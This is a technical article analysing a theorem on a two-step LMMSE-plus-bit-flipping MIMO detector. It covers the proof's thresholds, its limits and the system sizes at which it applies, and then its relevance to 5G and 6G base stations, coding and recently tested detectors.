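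Two failure probabilities can both tend to zero at very different rates. At N = 1,000,000 and ρ = 4 log N, twice the threshold, the neighbour calculation gives ML detection a failure probability of about 5 in 100 million. For the two-step detector, the paper's bound on the first step alone is 1.04, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

For small systems, the two-step detector does fail more often than ML detection, so the gap is not just a weakness of the bounds. When N = 2 and the SNR ρ is very high, ML detection fails with probability about 1.25/ρ, and the two-step detector with probability about 0.028/√ρ. At 60 dB, that is about 1 failure per million words for ML detection and 28 for the two-step detector. The extra failures come from channels like the one above, whose columns nearly cancel. In these failures, the linear estimate gets both bits wrong, and the search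 can't correct them one at a time.

### Below the threshold

Finding the ML word, which minimizes the objective, is a different task from finding the transmitted word, because the two words differ at low SNR. At a fixed SNR, a constant fraction of the ML word's bits are wrong, so for large N it lies outside the ball where the proof controls the objective. The theorem leaves open whether a fast method can find the ML word in this case.

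The theorem proves failure of ML detection only for SNRs at or below 2 log N − log log N − s_N, where s_N grows without limit. 量子位 therefore overstated the result when it wrote both that the algorithm hits the ML threshold exactly and that even ML detection begins to fail when the SNR is slightly below 2 log N.

The recovery proof also works slightly below 2 log N, at an SNR of 2 log N − C for any fixed number C, although Papailiopoulos does not state this. In the inner region, lowering the SNR by C multiplies the union bound for sets of k wrong bits by about e^(Ck/2). The factorial k! still keeps the sum over k finite, and the factor 1/√(log N) still takes it to zero. The other steps still hold by a wide margin. ML detection also succeeds at these SNRs. The argument doesn't extend down to 2 log N − log log N.

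### One word at a time

The theorem bounds the failure probability for each word separately. It does not guarantee that there is a channel draw for which the detector succeeds on every word. An attempt to prove that stronger statement fails at the first step.

A large square Gaussian channel nearly wipes out some direction v. Suppose the transmitter sends the signs of v's entries. This word has a large component along v, about 0.80√N when v has length 1. The channel passes on almost none of that component, and the LMMSE estimate shrinks it nearly to zero. The estimate of bit i is then close to

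xᵢ*·(1 − 0.80·√N·|vᵢ|).

The numbers √N·vᵢ behave like standard Gaussians, and the estimate of bit i has the wrong sign whenever √N·vᵢ exceeds 1.25 in absolute value. This happens for about 21% of the bits, even at an SNR of 2 log N and however large N is. For large enough N, the starting word is outside the controlled ball, so the proof does not apply to it. Bit flipping might still succeed from there.

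The bounds on the cost near the true word would still hold after the change. To cover all words at once, they would have to allow every choice of sign for the k wrong columns. This multiplies the number of cases by 2^k, which the factorial offsets.

The transmitted word must therefore be independent of the channel H. Ordinary data satisfy this condition, but the theorem does not cover a transmitter or adversary that chooses the word after seeing H.

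A similar limit applies to signal power. If ML detection returns the true word on some draw, it still does at higher power with the same channel and noise. Nobody has proved this for the two-step detector, because its starting word also changes with the SNR. The bounds on the cost hold for every ρ ≥ 2 log N on the same draw, but the proof bounds the errors in the starting word separately at each SNR.

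### Exact arithmetic

The O(N³) count is for operations on exact real numbers and assumes an exact value of √(ρ/N). No physical receiver works this way, because a real number can have infinitely many digits. Papailiopoulos explicitly claims no bound for finite precision or on the number of bit operations.

It remains open whether the detector still recovers the word when it rounds its calculations, and how many digits it needs, since arithmetic on longer numbers takes more time.

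Arithmetic rounding errors are unlikely to do much harm near the threshold. The error in solving a linear system grows roughly with the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of its matrix. With the regularising term, this ratio is at most about 1 + 4ρ, or 56 at N = 1,024 and ρ = 2 log N. Single-precision arithmetic has about seven significant digits and would lose fewer than two of them. Without the regularising term, the ratio would typically be about ten million.

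Entries of the LMMSE estimate that are very close to zero could still get the wrong sign. This would add a few wrong bits to the search's starting point, which the search can tolerate.

Rounding errors can build up during the search because the receiver updates the vector q after each flip instead of recomputing it, and there can be as many as 40,960 flips at N = 1,024. An error larger than the cutoff 1/N could make a useless flip look helpful. Recomputing q occasionally would limit the build-up.

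A finite-precision theorem therefore looks achievable for SNRs near the threshold, though it would have to bound all these errors together. Covering every higher SNR, as the exact theorem does, would be harder, because the regularising term shrinks as ρ grows and the linear system can become much more sensitive to rounding.

### How large N must be for the proof to apply

The theorem concerns the limit of large N, but its proof consists of explicit inequalities, so we can calculate the N at which each one begins to hold. The table lists these values at ρ = 2 log N for the steps as written in the paper, ignoring rounding to whole numbers.

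| Step in the proof | Condition | log N | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average squared error of LMMSE is at most 2N/√(log N) | N ≥ 256 log N | 7.6 | 1,940 |
| The bound on the first step's failure probability, 2/(log N)^(1/4), is below 1 | log N > 16 | 16 | 8.9 million |
| The controlled ball is smaller than the whole space | log N > 256 | 256 | 10^111 |
| The noise bound in the outer region holds | log N > 160(1 + 3 log log N) | 4,160 | 10^1,807 |
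| The noise bound in the inner region holds | (log N)^(1/4) ≥ 9/log 2 | 28,400 | 10^12,300 |
| The union bound on column sums in the inner region works | √(log N) > 8(1 + 3 log log N) | 77,400 | 10^33,600 |
| The union bound on column sums in the whole ball works | x > 512(1 + log(x/4)), where x = (log N)^(1/4) | 2.7×10^14 | A number with about 118 trillion digits |

The condition in the table's last row determines when the whole proof takes effect. The ball contains words with up to 4N/x wrong bits, and the logarithm of their number is about (4N/x)(1 + log(x/4)). The union bound works once this logarithm is smaller than N/128, the exponent in the bound for a single set. That happens when x exceeds about 4,056. Since log N = x⁴, log N must exceed about 4,056⁴.

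These sizes measure the slack in the proof, not the detector's performance. The two AI models simplified the proof, under Papailiopoulos's direction, until he could check it by hand. At N = 1,024, the proof allows up to about 631 wrong bits after the first step, more than random guessing would leave, whereas the large-system formula predicts about 36.

Better constants alone would not help much. The 1/128 comes from a simplified tail bound for the chi-square distribution, which describes a sum of squared standard Gaussians. Replacing that bound with the exact chi-square rate reduces the required log N only from 2.7×10^14 to 2.2×10^13. The required log N is this large mainly because the radius of the ball shrinks very slowly relative to N.

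A sharper estimate of the first step would allow a much smaller ball. If the share of wrong bits were as low as the large-system formula predicts, the condition in the last row would hold from about N = 10^35, which is a huge improvement but still far too large for practical use. A guarantee at practical sizes would probably need a different way of counting that focuses on the words the search is likely to visit.

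Some of the slow convergence is unavoidable. At exactly 2 log N, ML detection fails with probability at least about 1/√(4π log N), so the two-step detector's failure probability can't fall faster than that. A sharper proof could at best replace the first step's (log N)^(−1/4) with a term no larger than this one. To detect words reliably at moderate N, the receiver needs power above 2 log N, and a useful finite-N theorem would state how much.

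### Simulations and later work

The paper reports no simulations. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published simulations for this theorem, a sharper bound for finite N, or an extension. Older simulations of bit-flipping detectors are somewhat encouraging, but they mostly measure bit-error rates over complex-valued channels.

A simple direct test would draw real Gaussian channels and noise at SNRs around 2 log N, run the two-step detector, and count the words with at least one wrong bit. At N = 64, sphere decoding is fast enough to find the ML word on the same draws, so the test could also count how often the detectors disagree and which one is right. If the failure rate is near 10%, 10,000 words would be enough to estimate it to within about 0.3 percentage points (one standard error).

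Sphere decoding is infeasible at N = 1,024, but the neighbour calculation shows that ML detection fails on at least about 10% of words at 2 log N. The two-step detector would therefore be close to the best possible if it failed on 12%. If it failed on half the words, the asymptotic result would be a poor guide at that size.

*Approximate Message Passing with Random Initialization for Phase Retrieval* (2026) studies AMP on a related problem, in which the measurements do not reveal the sign or phase of each weighted sum. It splits every AMP iterate exactly into a signal part, a Gaussian part and a remainder, and shows that the remainder stays small for a number of iterations that grows with the size of the problem. For n unknowns, that number is n^(1/3) divided by a power of log n in one regime.

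Proving exact MIMO recovery through AMP would require this kind of control over growing numbers of iterations. But the phase-retrieval theorem only guarantees that, at a fixed ratio of measurements to unknowns above about 1.13, the estimate as a whole can match the true signal arbitrarily closely. Such an estimate can still have a few wrong signs, so the theorem does not provide the bit-by-bit control that exact recovery requires.

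The most natural extension of the new theorem is to non-square systems. With δN measurements for N bits and δ above 1, the linear estimate improves and the column lengths vary less. The same proof should then give a threshold of 2 log N/δ, the value that the neighbour calculation predicts for ML detection.

With fewer measurements than bits, the first step causes trouble. Even without noise, LMMSE cannot determine the part of the word that the channel removes completely, and its share of wrong bits approaches

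Q(√(δ/(1 − δ))).

With nine measurements for every ten bits, the share of wrong bits is about 0.13% and does not shrink as N grows. The proof as written needs this share to tend to zero, so extending it to this case would require either a better starting estimate or bounds that tolerate a constant share of wrong bits.

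## What it means for mobile networks

The theorem has little direct use in today's mobile networks. A 5G base station usually receives far fewer streams than it has antennas, so a linear detector is nearly as good as any other. The square Gaussian model is closer to systems researchers propose for later networks, though these also differ from it in several ways.

### Detection in a 5G base station

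When several phones transmit at once in the uplink, the base station has to separate their mixed streams. In the downlink, each phone knows only its own channel. The base station therefore adjusts the signals before sending them so that each phone receives mainly its own data, as *MMGaP* explains (Singh and Jamieson, 2025).

Ericsson's *AIR 6492*, a 5G radio, has 256 antenna elements connected to 64 receivers and handles up to 8 uplink and 16 downlink streams, according to its product page. The page for Samsung's *Massive MIMO Radio* lists the same stream counts for its 64-receiver models. Many sites have smaller radios. Ericsson's *Massive MIMO for superior network performance* (2025) recommends 64 radio chains (the electronics behind each separately controlled signal) among high-rise buildings, 32 in low-rise cities and 16 in suburbs and the countryside.

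A base station solves many small detection problems instead of one large one. 5G divides its frequency band into thousands of narrow subcarriers, each carrying its own mixture of streams. Bertuletti, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A 66Gbps/5.5W RISC-V Many-Core Cluster for 5G+ Software-Defined Radio Uplinks*, describe a heavily loaded uplink with 64 antennas and four streams per subcarrier. The receiver first combines the 64 antenna signals into 32 beams. It then estimates the channel from pilots, symbols it knows in advance, and applies LMMSE detection to each subcarrier. With 3,276 subcarriers and 12 data symbols in each one-millisecond slot, the receiver solves about 39,000 detection problems per millisecond.

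The slot length, which ranges from 1 ms down to about 0.015 ms depending on the subcarrier spacing, determines how fast the processing must be. Bertuletti and colleagues' 1,024-core processor took 1.7 ms to process a 1 ms slot, using less than 6 watts. They note that not every slot carries uplink data, so some of the work can continue into other slots.

Singh and Jamieson report that practical 5G deployments still use LMMSE (which engineers usually call MMSE) and zero-forcing, so the detector's first step is already standard.

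The arrays proposed for 6G are larger. Kim, Park and colleagues explain in *When 5G MIMO Scaling Breaks* (2026) that the shorter wavelengths at 7–8 GHz would let a panel the size of today's 64-port panels hold 256 or more ports. The number of streams need not grow as fast. In an outdoor city trial reported in *Extreme-MIMO Field Trials in 7 GHz Band* (2026), a 256-port base station sent eight streams to one user at more than 3 gigabits per second over 100 MHz. Bertuletti and colleagues expect 6G to move towards 128 antennas and 24 streams.

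### Complex signals and larger symbol sets

Radio signals have an amplitude and a phase, so engineers describe each symbol and each channel entry by a complex number. A receiver can turn a complex system with N antennas on each side into a real one of twice the size by replacing H with

[[Re H, −Im H], [Im H, Re H]],

where Re and Im are the real and imaginary parts. Every number in H appears twice in this matrix, apart from a sign, so its entries are not independent and the theorem does not apply to it as stated.

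The dependence is probably harmless for QPSK, the four-valued signal that carries one bit in its real part and one in its imaginary part. The two columns for the same symbol contain the same numbers, but they are perpendicular. For any fixed set of wrong bits, the sum of the signed columns still has independent Gaussian entries, as in the real model. The counting arguments should therefore still apply, with a threshold of about 2 log(2N) because there are 2N bits.

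The simulations by Grimaldi and colleagues use equal numbers of transmit and receive antennas, but they don't match the theorem's square case, because a complex channel with ±1 symbols gives the receiver twice as many real measurements as bits.

When the signal is strong, 5G systems use larger sets of symbol values, such as 16-QAM, 64-QAM and 256-QAM, named for the number of values in each set. In 16-QAM, the real and imaginary parts each take one of the values −3, −1, 1 and 3. For the same average power, neighbouring values are closer together than in QPSK. To restore the QPSK spacing, the transmitter needs 5 times the power (7 dB more) for 16-QAM and 85 times (19 dB more) for 256-QAM. By the same reasoning as for single wrong bits, the ML threshold should rise by these factors.

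The search would also have to change. Suppose a receiver represents each value as 2s + t, where s and t are ±1, and flips one of these bits at a time. If the true value is 1 and the current one is −1, a single flip gives either 3 or −3. Neither is closer to 1 than −1 is, so the search can get stuck even with one transmitter and no noise. Moving directly between symbol values avoids this problem.

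Grimaldi and colleagues found that their randomised detector degraded quickly with larger symbol sets when it worked on separate bits. A version that changes whole symbols made fewer errors than LMMSE for 16-QAM at every size they tested, up to 256×256 antennas. For 256-QAM at the largest size, it needed up to 10,000 iterations just to match LMMSE.

### More antennas than streams

The ratio of antennas to streams is the most important difference from the model, because spare antennas make interference easy to remove. With n antennas, k streams and independent Gaussian channels, zero-forcing keeps an average of (n − k + 1)/n of each stream's power and discards the rest along with the interference.

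| Antennas | Streams | Share of power kept | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 57/64 | 0.5 dB |
| 128 | 24 | 105/128 | 0.9 dB |
| 16 | 4 | 13/16 | 0.9 dB |
| 8 | 8 | 1/8 | 9 dB |
| 64 | 64 | 1/64 | 18 dB |

At best, a detector could remove all the interference and keep all the signal power, so the last column is a rough limit on what any detector can gain over zero-forcing. LMMSE already achieves part of that gain. A 64-antenna base station with eight streams could therefore gain at most about half a decibel, and even the proposed 6G system with 128 antennas and 24 streams could gain less than one decibel.

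A better detector could let the base station accept more streams. Singh and Jamieson argue that current systems are underused, since a base station could ideally serve as many users at once as it has antennas, and that linear detection prevents this. But Ericsson points out that downlink streams share the transmit power and interfere with one another, so adding more eventually reduces capacity.

### Correlated channels and imperfect estimates

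The proof relies on nearly perpendicular columns, but two phones close together can have similar columns because their signals reach the base station along similar paths.

Similar columns can trap the search even without noise. Suppose two columns have equal length and correlation c, the cosine of the angle between them, and both bits are wrong so that their errors partly cancel. By the earlier gain formula, correcting either bit alone lowers the cost by an amount proportional to 1 − 2c. If c is above ½, correcting either bit alone raises the cost, and more signal power does not help. For independent columns with N = 64, the correlation is typically only about 0.12.

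The effect of higher frequencies on correlation depends on the surroundings. Kim and colleagues report that signals arrive from a narrower range of directions at higher frequencies, which makes the signals at neighbouring antennas more alike. But a panel of the same size also holds more antennas, so it can separate closely spaced paths. Outdoors, the channel can therefore support as many streams as at lower frequencies, or more.

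The theorem also assumes that the receiver knows H exactly, whereas a real receiver estimates it from pilots, which are known sequences sent by the transmitters. Without help from other subcarriers, the receiver needs pilots lasting at least N symbol periods to tell N transmitters apart. If all N transmitters in the square model send pilots of that minimum length at normal power, errors in the channel estimate double the noise in each data measurement, a loss of 3 dB. Longer pilots or smoothing across subcarriers would reduce the loss.

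More streams also need more pilots. In the *EqDeepRx* simulations (Honkala, Korpi and colleagues, 2026), pilots take up one or two of the 14 symbols in a slot, with separate positions for up to four users. A system with 64 users would have to send many more pilots or space them further apart, even though the channel changes as people move. Kim and colleagues list this among the main obstacles for arrays with hundreds of ports, where channel estimates take a lot of resources to obtain and quickly go out of date.

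Transmissions in neighbouring cells also cause interference, which acts as noise that is correlated between the receiver's antennas. Honkala and colleagues' receiver estimates these correlations and includes them in its LMMSE formula. The theorem covers only independent noise of equal strength at every antenna.

### Error-correcting codes

Mobile networks can tolerate some errors in the raw bits because the transmitter adds redundant bits that let the receiver correct them. 5G uses low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes for data, in which each redundant bit completes a check on a small group of other bits. If decoding fails, the base station requests a retransmission.

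Coding removes the need for an SNR that grows with N. At an SNR of 8.3, for example, LMMSE gets about 6% of the bits wrong in any large square system. If the errors are scattered at random, an ideal code can correct them by using about a third of the transmitted bits for redundancy. The same power and code then work for 64 streams or a million, whereas uncoded recovery of a million bits needs an SNR of about 27.6. Because coding permits positive data rates at constant SNR, Papailiopoulos treats capacity as a separate question.

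The redundancy takes up capacity that could carry data, and a detector that leaves fewer errors lets the transmitter use less redundancy. But the best detector for reducing redundancy is the one that gives the decoder the most information about the bits, which may not be the one that most often gets the whole word right.

LDPC decoders work best with a confidence for each bit, usually a log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the bit is 0 to the probability that it is 1. A value near zero means the bit is uncertain, so the decoder can change it if it conflicts with the parity checks. On a simple Gaussian channel, keeping only the signs of these values can raise the required signal-to-noise ratio by about 2 dB at low data rates.

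The two-step detector returns only signs, but its gains Δᵢ could supply rough confidences without extra computation. When the search stops, −Δᵢ/2 is the logarithm of how many times more likely the returned word is than the same word with bit i flipped. This overstates the confidence, because the best word with the opposite value of bit i may differ in other bits too.

In *Learning Successive Interference Cancellation for Low-Complexity Soft-Output MIMO Detection*, Fesl and Capar (2026) use a similar one-bit comparison when their detector finds no candidate with the opposite bit value. They distrust the result, so they divide it by five and cap it.

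Their simulations also show that fewer raw bit errors don't always mean better reception. Successive interference cancellation decides one stream, subtracts it from the received signal and continues with the next. With two antennas on each side and 16-QAM, it got fewer raw bits wrong than LMMSE, yet more blocks failed after LDPC decoding, especially at high SNR. Fesl and Capar attribute this to errors that spread from one stream to the next and to confidence values that were too high. A bit-flipping detector would also need to be tested with decoding before anyone could say that it increases data rates.

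### What the extra step would cost

LMMSE receivers already perform the O(N³) part of the two-step detector, and the bit flips in the second step usually add little computation. At N = 64 and an SNR of 2 log N, correcting the roughly four wrong bits takes about 500 multiplications, compared with 175,000 for the first step.

This comparison is a little too favourable. The part of the solution that takes the most computation depends only on the channel, so a receiver can reuse it for as long as its channel estimate stays valid. Each new received signal then needs only about 8,000 multiplications for the linear estimate, and the search has to run again each time. Four flips still take little computation, but a search that ran to the theorem's flip limit would take more multiplications than the whole first step. A base station has to meet its deadline on every subcarrier, so it would probably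 set a much lower limit, and the proof would not cover searches stopped by that limit.

### Detectors tested in 2025 and 2026

For small square systems, a search through a short list of candidates comes very close to ML detection. The detector in Vijayan's *Near-Optimal Low-Complexity MIMO Detection via Structured Reduced-Search Enumeration* (2026) tries every possible value for one stream, then picks the best value for each remaining stream in turn. It repeats this with each stream going first and keeps the word that best fits the received signal. With eight antennas on each side and QPSK, it compares 32 complete words instead of all 65,536.

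In uncoded simulations with independent Gaussian channels, Vijayan saw no noticeable loss relative to ML detection with up to four antennas on each side, and a loss of less than 0.1–0.2 dB with six or more. The largest system tested was 8×8. This detector's confidences are also too high, for the same reason as those from single flips.

Singh and Jamieson's detector, MMGaP, runs on graphics processors (GPUs) and works similarly to the two-step detector. It starts from the LMMSE estimate and looks for a nearby word of lower cost. It searches by simulating a physical system whose variables settle at positive or negative values, whereas the two-step detector flips bits. It runs 32 simulations in parallel for each detection problem and keeps the best result.

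In a simulated 5G uplink with LDPC decoding and a 100 MHz band, the detector gave each user a data rate about 50 megabits per second higher than LMMSE did over most of the SNR range. This was with eight antennas and eight users, and the gain was similar or larger with 16 of each. These results assume that the receiver knows the channel perfectly.

The 8×8 system needed about 30 Nvidia A100 GPUs to keep up with the signal. Singh and Jamieson put the retail price of these GPUs at $225,000, which would add about 20% to the cost of a cell site. The two-step detector's search does far less arithmetic per problem, but nobody appears to have tested it under the same conditions.

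EqDeepRx, from Honkala and colleagues at Nokia Bell Labs, instead keeps linear detection and improves the processing before and after it. One neural network cleans up the channel estimate. Two linear detectors then separate the streams, and further networks process each stream on its own and produce a confidence for every bit. The computation grows almost in proportion to the number of streams.

The EqDeepRx simulations used 16 receive antennas and two to four streams, mostly with 64-QAM, and included moving users, estimated channels and interference from a neighbouring cell. EqDeepRx had lower error rates than a conventional LMMSE receiver. With so many spare antennas, separating the streams was not the main difficulty, and the neural networks helped mostly by dealing with problems that the square Gaussian model leaves out.

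Other learned detectors target square systems. *Sparse Graph Neural Networks With Spectral Virtual Nodes for MIMO Detection* (2026) combines a neural network with approximate message passing (AMP) and tests the resulting detector on systems from 16×16 to 64×64, with QPSK and 16-QAM over independent and correlated channels. The 64-QAM tests use twice as many receive antennas as streams because AMP-based detectors need the extra antennas for larger symbol sets.

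### Which systems are closest to the theorem

The theorem does not help on very noisy links, where no detector can reliably recover a whole uncoded word. Networks handle weak signals by sending fewer streams, using smaller symbol sets and adding redundancy.

Better detection also helps little when noise, rather than interference between streams, causes most of the errors. Singh and Jamieson found that their detector had no advantage over LMMSE at around 0 dB with eight users. With 32 antennas and 32 users, it was worse than LMMSE at very low SNR, and they suggest that a base station should switch back to LMMSE in that case.

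The theorem is most relevant to an uplink with many simultaneous users, about as many antennas as users, strong signals and small symbol sets. Singh and Jamieson's 32×32 test is close to this case. It represents a base station serving many simple devices, such as sensors, over a narrow 10 MHz band with at most 16-QAM. Each device needs little data, so serving many at once matters more than sending many bits per symbol. If the devices stay in one place, their channels change slowly and are easier to estimate.

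Existing base stations can also be square, but only at small sizes. Vijayan describes sites with four antennas below 3 GHz, where an operator may want to serve four phones at once to meet growing demand for uplink data. Linear detection performs poorly there because no antennas are left over to cancel interference. A result about the limit of large N is of little use at such a site, and with QPSK the receiver could check all 256 candidates.
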